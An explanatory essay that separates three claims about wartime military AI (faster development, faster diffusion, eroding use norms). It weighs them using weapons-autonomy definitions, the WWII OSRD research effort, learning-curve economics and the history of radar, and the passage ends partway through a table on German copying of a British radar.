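# Whether wartime use speeds the spread of military AI and weakens the limits on its use

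## The three claims and what would count as evidence

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does some of the work of people in armed forces, such as recognising objects in images, sorting intelligence, steering vehicles, and proposing targets or plans. It has been used most heavily in the wars of the 2020s, above all in Ukraine since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Many people who write about these wars expect them to do for AI what earlier wars supposedly did for radar and the aeroplane, and they usually mean one or more of three claims.

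The development claim is that war shortens the development cycle, the time between recognising a military need and giving troops a working system. The diffusion claim is that combat use speeds diffusion, the spread of a technology or technique from its first user to others. The norm claim is that combat use erodes use norms, the shared expectations, written or unwritten, about when and how armed forces may use a weapon.

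One war often supplies the examples for all three claims, so people tend to argue for them together. An invented case shows that each effect can occur without the others. Suppose Norland and Sudland fight for three years. Norland's army asks for a device that detects incoming shells and gets it in eight months, while similar peacetime projects took five years. No rule restricts such devices, and Norland keeps this one secret and puts it in storage at the armistice. The war sped up development, but the device did not spread. Sudland fires a guided rocket that it bought a decade earlier and that no other country had wanted. Foreign officers see it work, and twelve governments order it within two years, so the war sped up diffusion without any new development. Both navies also lay sea mines, which every navy already owns, in a strait that a treaty had closed to mining. Few governments protest,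 and after the peace several delete the prohibition from their naval manuals, so the norm against mining the strait weakened even though the mines were neither new nor newly acquired.

Each claim therefore needs its own evidence. A record of fast wartime engineering does not support the norm claim, and a collapse of restraint is not evidence of how quickly engineers worked.

### Terminal guidance, autonomous weapons and decision support

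An attack with a modern weapon is a sequence of steps. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021), a Washington think tank, lists them as acquiring, tracking and identifying possible targets, alerting an operator to them, ranking them, timing the shot and homing in. Engineers can hand any of these steps to software. Which step they hand over matters more for policy than how advanced the software is. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, notes that American definitions are based on the operator's role in choosing and engaging targets rather than on technical sophistication.

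Those definitions come from the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. Under it, a weapon is autonomous if, once switched on, it can "select and engage targets" with no further action by an operator. This includes weapons that a supervisor can override, as long as they need no further input to attack. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

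Terminal guidance, software that steers a drone over the last stretch to a target an operator has chosen, counts as semi-autonomous. For example, the pilot of an FPV ("first-person view") drone, a small, cheap drone flown through its onboard camera and often carrying explosives, picks out a truck. Near the ground, enemy jamming, the disruption of radio links or satellite navigation, cuts the connection, and the software keeps the drone on that truck. If the software loses the truck and selects another vehicle by itself, the drone has become an autonomous weapon, perhaps without any change that a bystander could see. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), since replaced by the 2023 version, required designers to ensure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform would not pick new targets after losing its link.

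Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from that review, as are some supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against sudden attack. Programme managers who want to move quickly therefore have a reason to classify a weapon as semi-autonomous.

AI decision support is software that sorts intelligence and proposes targets or plans for people to approve. A defence bill in the US House of Representatives, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, draws a usable boundary around systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about the use of force. Some military AI does less. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) describe a system that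 merges sensor data into one picture for commanders and recommends nothing, though they concede that the picture may still sway a decision.

All of these boundaries are in dispute. In *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argue that the Pentagon should treat targeting software as an autonomous weapon, since the decision to strike is increasingly made there rather than in the drone. Their formal definition covers software that can select and engage targets without an operator. A looser sentence covers any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which would include decision-support software even when a person approves every strike. The formal definition follows from the Pentagon's own logic, but the looser one would erase the distinction between software that advises a commander and software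 that replaces one.

Others dispute the starting point. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that the American definition, which many states and campaign groups share in substance, covers landmines and missile interceptors that have existed for decades. The Pentagon exempts mines from the directive, but they fit the definition. They cite a 2017 British military document as the other extreme. It reserved "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction" and then declared that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons. The long-running Geneva talks on autonomous weapons settled on a definition in 2026, close to the American one but limited to weapons that can cause loss of life. Lundgren and Wood think this definition also covers far too much.

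The American text may also change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. That deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

The spread of autonomous weapons is hard to date because the year of first use shifts by decades depending on the definition. Even with a fixed definition, an outsider often cannot tell how a force used a weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that could plausibly run a whole mission alone, but whose operators, according to the company's chief executive in 2023, still make the final decision on each attack. Some analysts believe that the Turkish Kargu-2 drone attacked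 without an operator's control in Libya's civil war, but its manufacturer disputes this. A claim that autonomy "has spread" to an army may therefore mean that the army owns a capable weapon, that it has switched on the weapon's autonomous mode, or only that a seller called the weapon autonomous.

### The comparison with peacetime

A weapon's success in a war does little by itself to show that the war sped its arrival or spread. Showing that requires an estimate of how much later the weapon would have arrived, or how much less it would have spread, without the war. Historians can't observe that alternative, so they approximate it by extending the prewar trend, or by looking at countries that stayed out of the war or related technologies for which it created no demand. But the war can affect each of these comparisons too. Governments that expect a war start spending before it begins, which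 steepens the prewar trend, and neutral countries copy those that are fighting. Rough agreement between two or three such comparisons is usually the best historians can hope for.

The problem is harder for military AI because much of the underlying work is civilian. Companies improve image recognition for phones, cars and warehouses whether or not anyone is at war. If a drone in 2026 recognises vehicles far better than a drone did in 2021, much of the gain would have come without the war. The war's contribution was the work of soldiers and engineers who gathered battlefield images, fitted the software to cheap aircraft and found out what survives jamming.

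Inventions that predate a war make the development cycle look shorter than it was. Suppose a laboratory spends six years on a sensor in peacetime and an army fields it one year after war breaks out. The army went from need to front line in one year, but that year covered only the last stage of a seven-year job, so the fair comparison is with how long that stage takes in peacetime.

Claims about autonomy can also credit a war with technology that predates it. Just Security traces the Israeli Harpy, a drone that finds and destroys radar emitters, to the early 1990s, and judges it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's technical definition. The wars of the 2020s therefore can't be credited with the invention of such weapons, though they might have made them cheap or made commanders willing to use them. Sometimes it is unclear which war to credit. Delta, the software Ukrainian units use to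 share a live map of the battlefield, began in 2016 as a volunteers' digital map for soldiers in the Donbas, according to CSIS. Counting from the 2022 invasion would miss six years of work. Fighting in the Donbas had begun in 2014, so those years were wartime too. Delta may still support the development claim, but it would show much slower development than a 2022 start date suggests.

Diffusion is measured by the diffusion lag, the time between one side's first combat use of a weapon and a stated later event, such as another actor's first use. The peacetime comparison is ordinary arms sales and imitation, which spread weapons without any war. The argument that combat adds to this spread rests mostly on information. A combat-proven weapon is one that armies have used in war often enough for outsiders to judge whether it works, and a buyer will pay for that knowledge. But outsiders may judge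 that it doesn't work. War also gives the enemy a reason to find countermeasures (devices or tactics that reduce a weapon's effect), and foreign buyers see those too. Combat use may therefore slow the spread of a weapon that looked impressive at trade fairs.

### Famous successes and the cases nobody remembers

On September 30, 2026, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. The team building it is called Project Agincourt. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that Hegseth took the name from the battle of 1415, in which an outnumbered English army used longbows to beat the French, who later won the war. Hegseth called the longbow a new technology and compared it to cheap drones that defeat expensive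 weapons.

The longbow example has two other flaws. English armies had used massed longbows at Falkirk in 1298, decades before the Hundred Years' War began, so the war did not produce the weapon. And people remember Agincourt because the longbow succeeded there. Arguments from history tend to draw on famous successes like this one, which creates a selection bias. If a wartime ministry starts forty projects and five reach the front, a historian who studies only those five will conclude that war speeds up projects in general.

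The usual sample misses failures, which leave few memoirs, and secret successes, which may leave no public trace for decades. Leaving out the secret successes understates how fast wartime engineers worked and overstates how readily their inventions spread. A fair reference class, the set of past cases a forecaster uses to estimate how likely or how fast a new one will be, has to include both kinds of case.

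Estimates of diffusion have a version of the same problem, because counting only the armies that adopt a weapon makes it seem to spread faster than it does. Suppose that ten armies could adopt a weapon after its first use in combat. Three do so, after two, four and six years, and the other seven still have not after twenty. The average lag among the adopters is four years, but an accurate estimate for all ten armies has to count the other seven as cases in which the lag is at least twenty years. This matters a great deal for forecasts, because the early adopters of any new weapon are the first to show up in the data.

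### Owning a weapon and knowing how to use it

The longbow better illustrates another distinction, because the bow could spread much more easily than the skill to use it. Any kingdom could make one, but an archer needed years of practice to shoot a heavy bow well, and France suffered from the weapon for generations without building a comparable force.

Even cheap drones need several people to operate them. By CSIS's count, a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike mission takes three to six people to hit a target with one FPV drone: a pilot, a second operator who monitors sensors and electronic warfare, an engineer who readies the payload, and a commander who decides on the attack. Buying drones does not give an army these people, so what it can do with the drones depends on its adoption capacity, the money and organisational change that an actor needs to use an innovation well.

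Evidence about diffusion should distinguish when an actor first obtained a weapon, first used it, and began to use it regularly and effectively. News reports are best for establishing the first date and nearly useless for the last. AI could shorten the time between these dates, because software that guides a weapon on its final approach replaces some of what a good pilot knows, but it doesn't replace what engineers and commanders know.

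### Broken rules and rules that people no longer believe

Norm erosion means a lasting fall in compliance with a use norm, or in the belief that the norm is binding. A single violation, however terrible, isn't necessarily erosion. Thefts happen every day without weakening the belief that the law against theft is binding.

How governments respond to a violation is better evidence of whether a limit is weakening than the violation itself. A government that denies the act, blames a subordinate or pleads an exception still treats the rule as binding. The International Court of Justice reasoned in its 1986 judgment on Nicaragua's case against the United States that a state confirms a rule when it defends its conduct by appealing to an exception. The evidence of erosion is stronger when a government openly claims a right to do the forbidden thing, other governments stop protesting, or military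 manuals drop the prohibition.

A norm can erode only if somebody held it, though, and whether anybody held one on autonomous weapons is much less clear than campaigners on either side suggest. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-education site, collects the competing standards. Britain refers to "appropriate human oversight", NATO to "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and 42 states, in a joint statement of September 2025, to "meaningful human control". The United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". The US phrase is flexible by design. Just Security cites a 2016 US statement that the right level depends on the circumstances. Commanders can hardly break such a flexible standard visibly, so its erosion is also hard to detect.

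*Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, quotes a Russian diplomat who told a UN debate in May 2023 that many delegations gave priority to human control, while for Russia "the priorities are somewhat different". If Russian drones choose their own targets, Russia is therefore not abandoning a rule it had accepted. The norm claim would gain support only if the war led governments that had accepted some form of human control to begin giving it up.

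Wartime exceptions complicate the count further. Directive 3000.09 lets senior officials ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the special review of autonomous weapons "in cases of urgent military need". An American weapon that reached the front under such a waiver would formally comply with the policy. One waiver would mean little, but waivers granted routinely, and still granted after the fighting stopped, would be norm erosion in the full sense, even if no rule was broken. Nobody can yet know which wartime practices in Ukraine and other current wars will continue after the fighting ends.

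## How war shortens development cycles, and what it cannot hurry

The United States kept unusually good records of its research in the Second World War, so that effort is a good test of the claim that war speeds development. In June 1940, a year and a half before the country entered the war, the engineer Vannevar Bush persuaded President Franklin Roosevelt to set up a committee of civilian scientists to work on weapons. A year later Roosevelt enlarged it into the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which also covered military medicine. OSRD paid universities and firms to do the research, and had spent about $536 million by the time it closed. The government had previously funded very little research outside agriculture.

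The economists Gross and Sampat (2020) describe how the agency worked in *Organizing Crisis Innovation*, relying heavily on participants' accounts. They warn that participants may not be objective, and that without a comparison case nobody can say which features of the effort were essential. Their account is still detailed enough to show where wartime development gains time and where it stalls.

### From a military need to a working device

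War changes which weapons requests get attention and how quickly officials answer them. OSRD's first condition for any project was that it help win the current war, so its leaders put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rocketry, which they saw as a weapon for future wars. Bush recalled that his committee could review a project within a week. Contractors usually began work based on a letter of intent, weeks or months before signing a contract.

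Urgency can't supply a solution that nobody has found yet, though. When Japan seized Java in 1942, American forces lost nearly all their supply of quinine, the standard malaria drug. OSRD supported tests of more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people. One result was chloroquine, which transformed the treatment of malaria after the war but came too late for the troops. The troops took atabrine instead, a German drug sold in the United States before the war.

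OSRD's annual budget grew from $6.2 million in 1940–41 to $142.5 million two years later, but the agency was shorter of researchers than of money. By the autumn of 1941, before Pearl Harbor, its projects involved 78 percent of the country's leading physicists and 52 percent of its leading chemists. Some members of Bush's committee doubted that uranium research should get any of the few first-rate physicists available, because other problems looked more urgent. A bigger budget would not have settled that argument, because nobody could train more first-rate physicists in time.

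Fighting also exposes faults that a test range misses, because the enemy is looking for them. After Pearl Harbor, OSRD began work on jamming enemy radar and on defeating the enemy's own jamming, and the laboratory it set up for this at Harvard grew to about 800 people. Enemy action can also slow development, as the loss of Java did. Even useful discoveries at the front can delay production, because every correction requires a design change. Ford blamed design changes, among other things, for its slow start in building B-24 bombers at its Willow Run plant.

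Engineers also need to hear about faults quickly and accurately. OSRD assigned military liaison officers to its divisions and sent scientists to the front, partly because soldiers who tested devices without expert help often misused them or drew the wrong conclusions. The scientists had to stop troops from giving up on equipment that failed on first use, and from using it for jobs it could not do. Even then, troops did not always want what the laboratories sent. Soldiers disliked atabrine's side effects, and generals hesitated to force it on them until Douglas MacArthur more or less ordered his men to take it. Secrecy also got in the way, since scientists could learn about another division's work only as far as their own required.

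### Paying for failures

Peacetime funders usually try to avoid paying twice for the same result. OSRD deliberately paid for several approaches at once when it did not know which would work. In 1942 it was backing five methods of producing material for an atomic bomb, and its scientists proposed building pilot plants for all five before anyone had shown that one would work at scale. It dropped two of them in 1943. Engineers designed some of the full-size factories and began building them before they could learn anything from the pilot plants, a practice that one wartime historian called a "telescoping of stages".

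Such parallel bets can interfere with each other, as may have happened with penicillin. OSRD's medical committee expected that chemists would soon make the drug synthetically, and it helped drug firms grow it from mold as a fallback. The synthetic programme failed, despite early promises of success within months. According to one historian whom Gross and Sampat cite, the prospect of a cheap synthetic drug may also have delayed the natural one by making firms slower to invest in factories for it. Haste had ethical consequences too, as some OSRD contractors tested treatments on prisoners and people in institutions, which today's rules would forbid.

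Once firms built the factories, output rose quickly. American plants made 117.5 billion units of penicillin in June 1944 and nearly 650 billion in June 1945. At about a million units per patient, the 1945 output was enough to treat about 650,000 people a month. The cost of 100,000 units fell from $20 to less than a dollar.

### Drawing on the knowledge at hand

James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of Bush's deputies, thought basic research should be done before a crisis. During the war, researchers had to use "the basic knowledge at hand". The histories of OSRD's best-known projects mostly support his view. Alexander Fleming reported in 1929 that a mold inhibited bacteria, and a team at Oxford purified the active substance, penicillin, about a decade later. Physicists understood the principles of radar before the war, though they could not yet generate enough power at the short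 wavelengths that made it most useful.

The atomic bomb is harder to reconcile with Conant's view. Two German chemists produced the first recognised evidence of nuclear fission in 1938, and the United States tested a bomb in July 1945. In between, scientists had to do a good deal of fundamental physics, and they achieved the first controlled chain reaction only in December 1942. War evidently can speed up basic research when a known result points to a weapon and a government will pay for every route to it, though in this case the known result came from peacetime research.

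Penicillin had been known for more than a decade before the United States organised its production during the Second World War, and no company had turned it into a medicine. That is decent evidence that the war brought the drug forward by years, but we can infer little from it about how quickly anyone would have discovered penicillin.

A war that only used up existing knowledge might be followed by less invention. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2020) used patents to look for the long-run effect. They collected records of all 2,254 OSRD contracts, identified 3,137 patented inventions that the agency had funded, and matched these to the full record of American patents. They grouped the patents into clusters, each covering one field of technology in one county, such as electronics in Middlesex County, Massachusetts. They calculated the share of each cluster's 1941–48 patent applications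 that had OSRD funding, then compared the growth of patenting from 1930 to 1970 in clusters with large and small shares.

Before the war, clusters where the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) would fund a larger share of patents had grown no faster than others. Their patenting surged during the war, fell briefly, and then outgrew that of other clusters. A doubling of the OSRD share was associated with 20 percent more patents a year by 1960 and 30 percent more by 1970. By 1970, clusters with the largest shares were producing 40 to 60 percent more patents than clusters with no OSRD patents, depending on the comparison. The extreme case is Middlesex County, home of the MIT Radiation Laboratory, where communications patents rose almost thirtyfold during the war and fell afterwards, but were still more than ten times their prewar level by 1965. In the published version, Gross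 and Sampat (2023) conclude that the effects lasted until at least the 1970s.

OSRD chose contractors who could deliver quickly, and they may have been about to grow anyway. The similar growth rates before 1940 count against this but can't rule it out. Gross and Sampat also checked whether later Cold War contracts explained the growth, and found similar effects in places that received many such contracts and places that received few. They think the growth came from firms, inventors and institutions that gathered around the new technologies and attracted others.

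The effect came entirely from the 5 percent of counties that had patented most in the 1930s. Some inventors and firms may have moved to these counties from elsewhere, so the estimates measure the widening gap between places, not the total gain to the country. A separate comparison suggests a national gain. By 1970, American patenting in the fields that OSRD had funded most heavily had grown over 50 percent more than foreign patenting in those fields. War research could therefore raise later invention, but much of the gain took decades to arrive. In the American Economic Association interview *The roots of US innovation clusters* (2024), Sampat said that he and Gross had tried to be careful about generalising from such an unusual shock.

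### Wright's law

A device does an army little good if there are twelve of them. The standard account of why large orders make weapons cheaper comes from the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright, who proposed in 1936 that the cost of building an aeroplane falls as a factory builds more of them. Wright later ran American aircraft production during the war. His rule is

c = c0·x^-b

where c is the cost of the latest unit, c0 the cost of the first, x the number built so far, and b a number that says how fast costs fall. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^-b. If b is about 0.32, that is 0.8, so every doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent.

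Suppose the first drone off a production line costs $1,000, and each doubling of total output cuts the unit cost by 20%. After ten doublings, the 1,024th drone costs about $107. To halve the cost again, the factory must build roughly 8,800 drones in all. A factory making ten a month would take eight and a half years to reach the 1,024th drone, while one making a hundred a month would take about ten months. War demand can therefore shorten the wait for a cheap weapon, if Wright's law describes cause and effect.

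It is hard to show that making more of something lowers its cost. Costs may fall for unrelated reasons, such as better machine tools, and lower prices may then bring in more orders. In normal markets output also tends to grow at a steady rate, so statisticians struggle to separate the effect of accumulated production from that of time. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) avoids much of this problem by studying the Second World War, when the armed forces ordered what the fighting required, with little regard to price, and production shot up and then fell. In its example, Ford's M-20 armoured car, monthly output peaked at 400 in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the next spring, yet the hours of labour per car kept falling as the total built went up.

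Lafond and colleagues added a time trend to Wright's formula and estimated both effects on three sets of data.

| Data | Average monthly fall | Share due to production experience | Share due to time trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per unit: 152 series, mostly aircraft, with ships and vehicles | 6.6% | about 67% | 33% |
| Unit costs of 523 military products | 0.8% | about 40% | 60% |
| Contract prices across the War Department | 0.8% | about 46% | 54% |

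They conclude that experience and the time trend mattered roughly equally, which suggests the usual learning rate is too high. When they left time out, the labour data gave the familiar 20 percent fall per doubling of experience. With time included, their main estimate is about 14 percent for the same data and under 4 percent for the 523 products. Results varied widely between goods. Prices for the Quartermaster branch, which bought ordinary items such as clothing, rose during the war. The contract-price result is the least certain of the three, since the effect of experience disappears when each branch has its own time trend.

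The time-trend share covers every improvement that did not depend on how many units of a product a factory had already made, including research and new machinery funded for the war. It therefore doesn't show what would have happened in peace. In one version of the labour estimates, the trend alone is about 29 percent a year, far faster than factories normally improve. The war must have caused some of that improvement, but the method can't measure how much.

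Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning by Necessity*, raises a different problem. Officials gave aircraft orders to the plants they expected to deliver fastest, so a plant may have received more orders because it was improving, and not the other way round. Ilzetzki used monthly reports from 61 American aircraft plants. To isolate demand unrelated to a plant's own performance, he used the national output of the same broad type of aircraft, such as fighters or bombers, at all the other plants, because the mix of types depended mainly on military strategy.

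Measured this way, 1 percent more demand raised an average plant's productivity by about a third of a percent. The gains were much larger in plants that were already working near capacity. These plants subcontracted more of their work and held down absenteeism, and they seem to have replaced near-handmade production with assembly lines sooner. If Ilzetzki is right, big orders raised productivity largely by forcing managers to change how they built aircraft, and practice alone would have raised it less.

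Mass production also depended on keeping the design stable. Boeing settled the B-17 bomber's basic design after building 134 of nearly 7,000. Factories turned out standard aircraft, and the Army and Navy altered them afterwards at separate modification centres. This kept the production lines moving, but it meant that changes based on combat experience had to be made to finished aircraft. Drone makers in Ukraine face the same trade-off whenever they update a model already in production. Software avoids part of this problem because a correction, once written, costs almost nothing to copy. For the same reason, Wright's law applies much more to the price of drones than to the price of the software that guides them.

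### Did mobilisation make factories less productive?

The economic historian Alexander Field accepts that the cost of particular weapons fell but denies that American industry as a whole became more efficient. *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (Field 2025) reports that total factor productivity in manufacturing, which is output relative to labour and capital combined, rose by 3.05 percent a year from 1929 to 1941 and fell by 1.4 percent a year from 1941 to 1948. At those rates, factories were about 9 percent less productive in 1948 than in 1941, whereas the earlier trend would have made them about 24 percent more productive. *The Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Productivity Between 1941 and 1948* (Field 2023) estimates a steeper fall of 5.1 percent a year from 1941 to 1945.

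Field uses an imaginary economy that makes only heavy bombers, first the B-24 and then the B-29, to show how this can happen while every weapon gets cheaper. The cost of a B-24 falls steadily until production stops. Workers then strip out the special machine tools and install new ones, and the first B-29s cost far more than the last B-24s. Their cost then falls steadily too. Costs fall in almost every month, but productivity may be no higher at the end than at the beginning. Real factories went through many such changes. Shortages also led producers to hoard materials and left production lines idle. Much of what workers learned was of no use once the country stopped making the weapons.

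Field's example depends on what a B-29 was worth. It cost about three times as much as a B-24 on average, but it flew farther and carried more. If it was worth three B-24s, bomber prices had not risen, and productivity looks much better. No market set the value of a bomber, and government statisticians during the war assumed that munitions prices were flat. Field's comparison of 1941 with 1948 avoids much of this problem because he counts both as peacetime years, but it includes the disruption from converting factories back to civilian goods. The economist Robert Gordon remains unconvinced by Field's argument. The 1930s trend is also a high standard, though a lower one would not turn a fall in productivity into a rise.

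Field's argument is compatible with that of Lafond and colleagues, and even with Ilzetzki's. A plant can get much better at building one aircraft while the economy around it loses time and materials in switching between products. The lesson for the development claim is that governments knowingly accepted waste to gain wartime speed. In March 1942 the War Production Board, which directed American industry, put speed of delivery first among its criteria for placing contracts and left out price, which had been on the 1940 list.

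### The price of keeping inventions secret

Speed at the front can also hinder later inventors. During the war the US Patent Office issued more than 11,000 secrecy orders, which barred applicants from disclosing their inventions and held back their patents. Gross and Sampat (2022) report in *Crisis Innovation* that at the war's height more than half of the patents in sensitive fields such as radar and cryptography, and in some cases 90 percent, were being kept secret. The government lifted the orders all at once when the war ended.

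Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, found that firms under these secrecy orders moved their patenting into other fields, a shift that lasted until at least 1960. Some temporarily stopped patenting. The response was strongest among firms outside the war research effort, which suggests that government contracts made up for some of the loss. Inventors could not sell secret inventions, and later patents were less likely to cite inventions that had stayed secret for a long time.

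The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, reports in its *Fact of the Week* (2019) that secret patents from 1945 received 15 percent more citations than secret patents from 1940, which had generally been kept secret longer. The 1945 patents may have differed in other ways, so the longer secrecy may not explain the whole gap.

Gross finds that secrecy did succeed in keeping sensitive technology out of public view. A government can therefore develop weapons faster while slowing the spread of the ideas behind them.

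### Invention or fielding?

The case that war speeds fielding is strong. OSRD cut the time between a promising result and a usable product by starting work before contracts were signed, building factories early and putting scientists next to the people who used their devices. None of these methods depends on a scientific breakthrough. The evidence comes mainly from case histories, but Gross and Sampat's four are not all successes, since they include a failure and a drug that came too late.

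War also speeds invention, in the sense of turning known science into devices. OSRD contractors reported 7,910 inventions in a few years, many in fields where American firms had done little. Whether war speeds discovery is much more doubtful. Fission is the best example that it does, but even there the decisive finding came before the war. Wartime pressure is therefore likely to help a technology most when the underlying science is already mature, and least when it still depends on a new idea.

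The American experience may also exaggerate how much war speeds development in general. OSRD had a head start of a year and a half, and the factories it relied on were beyond the reach of enemy bombers. Britain and Germany had neither advantage for long, and a country under attack today has to develop weapons while protecting the people and plants that make them.

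## Radar: rapid improvement and rapid copying

Radar tests the development claim in countries without the American head start. It also bears on the diffusion claim, because the warring states captured one another's sets. A radar sends out short pulses of radio waves and detects their echoes. The delay before an echo returns gives the distance to an object, and the direction of the antenna gives the object's bearing. Shorter waves allow a smaller antenna and a sharper picture, so much of the wartime contest was to generate strong pulses at wavelengths of ten centimetres or less.

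### Four programmes before the war

In 1904 the German inventor Christian Hülsmeyer built a device that detected objects by reflected radio waves. Shipping lines admired it but did not buy it, and governments took up the idea only three decades later. *Technological Innovation During Protracted War*, a 2015 study prepared for the director of net assessment in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, traces radar programmes in Britain, Germany, the United States and Japan, all begun before the Second World War. American naval engineers detected a moving aircraft a mile away in late 1934. The German navy decided in April 1936 to put radar on its cruisers and battleships, and by that year the Japanese army had found that it could detect passing aircraft with radio waves.

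Britain began its radar programme because it feared bombing. In January 1935 a committee under the chemist Henry Tizard began looking for ways to get warning of air raids. Robert Watson Watt, who ran a government radio laboratory, had been asked about death rays and concluded that they would need too much power. His staff remembered that Post Office engineers had once noticed a radio beam bouncing off an aeroplane. After a successful test that February, the Air Ministry provided £12,300. By September 1939 it had placed contracts worth £10 million, and 18 coastal stations were sending reports to the fighter squadrons over land lines.

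So the war did not produce radar, though most of the funding for it came because war was expected. Hülsmeyer's failure to sell his device suggests that radar could have gone a long time without a civilian buyer.

British sets in 1939 were cruder than German ones, but the Royal Air Force (RAF) had worked out how to use them. In 1936 it began exercises at Biggin Hill airfield to test how well ground controllers could steer fighters towards bombers. The exercises were meant to last a few months but went on for two years, because the procedures for discarding contradictory reports, plotting tracks and assigning targets all proved inadequate. The system worked when German bombers came in August 1940.

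The cavity magnetron, however, was a major wartime invention. Two physicists at the University of Birmingham built this small device in 1940, and it produced powerful pulses at a wavelength of about ten centimetres, which prewar radar had lacked. It is the best evidence from radar that war speeds up invention as well as improvement.

### From 198 sorties to 47

Tizard had foreseen that good daytime defences would push an enemy into bombing at night, when a fighter would need its own radar. Work on airborne radar began before the war, but the sets were far from ready in 1939. During a raid on Birmingham in November 1940, the RAF had 100 aircraft in the air, but the only bomber the Germans lost was lost in an accident.

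In January 1941 the RAF flew 198 sorties for every German aircraft it shot down at night. That month the first radars built to guide a single fighter to a single bomber came into use, and a better airborne set followed in April. The figure fell to 47. Of the 435 night raiders shot down in 1941, 357 were lost from April onwards. Anti-aircraft gunners also improved, firing more than 6,000 shells per aircraft destroyed in autumn 1940, 3,195 in April 1941 and 1,830 by spring 1942. Part of their early trouble was that nobody had worked out how to connect the gun radars to the guns, until a group of scientists under the physicist Patrick Blackett devised a way to smooth the radar plots and pass them to the batteries.

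New equipment can't account for all of a fourfold gain in a few months. Crews were also gaining practice, controllers were changing their methods, and the nights were getting shorter. The figures measure the whole defence system, and they cover only the last stage of projects that had been under way for years.

Improvements at sea are even harder to assign to one cause. Radar let patrol aircraft find surfaced submarines 10 to 20 miles away but lost them within about three quarters of a mile, so crews could not finish attacks at night until aircraft were fitted with powerful searchlights, from June 1942. The Office of the Secretary of Defense study reports that U-boats sank 96 ships without losing a submarine before the RAF had a useful radar for this work. Afterwards they sank ten ships for each submarine lost, and by spring 1943 fewer than one. By then codebreaking and statistical analysis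 of tactics were also contributing.

### Why Germany and Japan gained less

Germany had the better technology in 1939 and was fighting the same war, so wartime pressure alone can't explain the difference. The German navy hid its air-warning radar from the air force until July 1938. When Hermann Göring protested, the navy told him the air force could invent its own. When the sets reached the air defences, commanders attached them to the existing network of ground observers, which was too slow to use them. Each air district defended its own targets, and controllers without a common picture sometimes sent up fighters that shot at one another. Germany put its air defences under one headquarters only in February 1944.

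Wartime urgency can shorten one development cycle by cancelling the next, as happened with some German radar work. In early 1941 an engineer at Telefunken proposed a night-fighter radar with a wavelength of 20 centimetres. Officials told him there was no time to experiment, and the firm built a 50-centimetre radar from familiar parts. According to Bauer (2004), in *Naxos, the History of a German Mobile Radar Direction Finder 1943-1945*, Hitler later ordered the end of every project that could not be promised for the front within six months. Germany closed its microwave laboratories at the end of November 1942.

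Japan's navy thought of radar as defensive and worried that the signals would give away its ships. It changed its mind after a battle in which it took no part. In March 1941, off Cape Matapan in Greece, British warships with radar surprised an Italian squadron at night and sank two heavy cruisers and two destroyers in about five minutes. Japanese officers did not know that British codebreakers had revealed the Italian sailing, so they credited radar alone. Partly because of this mistake, the navy ministry ordered a crash radar programme in August.

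Japan's radar programme went badly. The army and navy ran separate research and ended up with identification systems on different frequencies, so neither could recognise the other's aircraft. Civilian engineers could not board the warships that carried their sets. By one estimate Japan had 5 to 10 percent of the research staff that the United States thought necessary for a full radar programme. Hidetsugu Yagi, a Japanese professor, invented an antenna in 1926 that the British and Americans later used in their airborne radars. The Japanese military learned of its value for radar from British equipment captured at Singapore in 1942. At the end of the war Japanese sets were about as good as British ones had been in 1940.

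The study puts most of the blame on poor coordination and indifferent leaders. That explanation is persuasive for Germany, which started with a lead and had a strong electronics industry, but less so for Japan, where the shortage of engineers and parts might have been a sufficient cause even without rivalry between the services. Comparing four countries that differed in so many ways can't settle which causes mattered most.

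### The bomber near Rotterdam

H2S was a British radar that showed a bomber's crew a rough map of the ground at night or through cloud. It depended on the magnetron, and officials argued for months about whether to fly one over Germany, because the magnetron's core is a block of copper that would survive most crashes and demolition charges. In tests, a more fragile type of tube cut the range at which the crew could find a town from 35 miles to 10. The designers of H2S also said that Germany would need two years to turn a captured magnetron into a working radar. Winston Churchill released H2S to the bombers in September 1942. They first used it in a raid on the night of January 30, 1943, and three nights later a German fighter shot down an H2S-equipped bomber near Rotterdam.

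Copying a weapon can happen in stages. The Germans understood the device, built a copy of it, found a way to counter it, and put their own version into service, all at very different times.

| Stage | Event | Time after the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Engineers compare their own magnetron with a British one (March 17, 1943) | 6 weeks |
| Copying | A prototype copy of the whole radar is ready for testing | within 6 months |
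| Countering | First test flight of Naxos, a detector for H2S signals, in its aircraft version (September 11, 1943) | 7 months |
| Fielding, ground-mapping radar | About 35 sets of the German version, Berlin A, delivered (July 1944) | 17 months |
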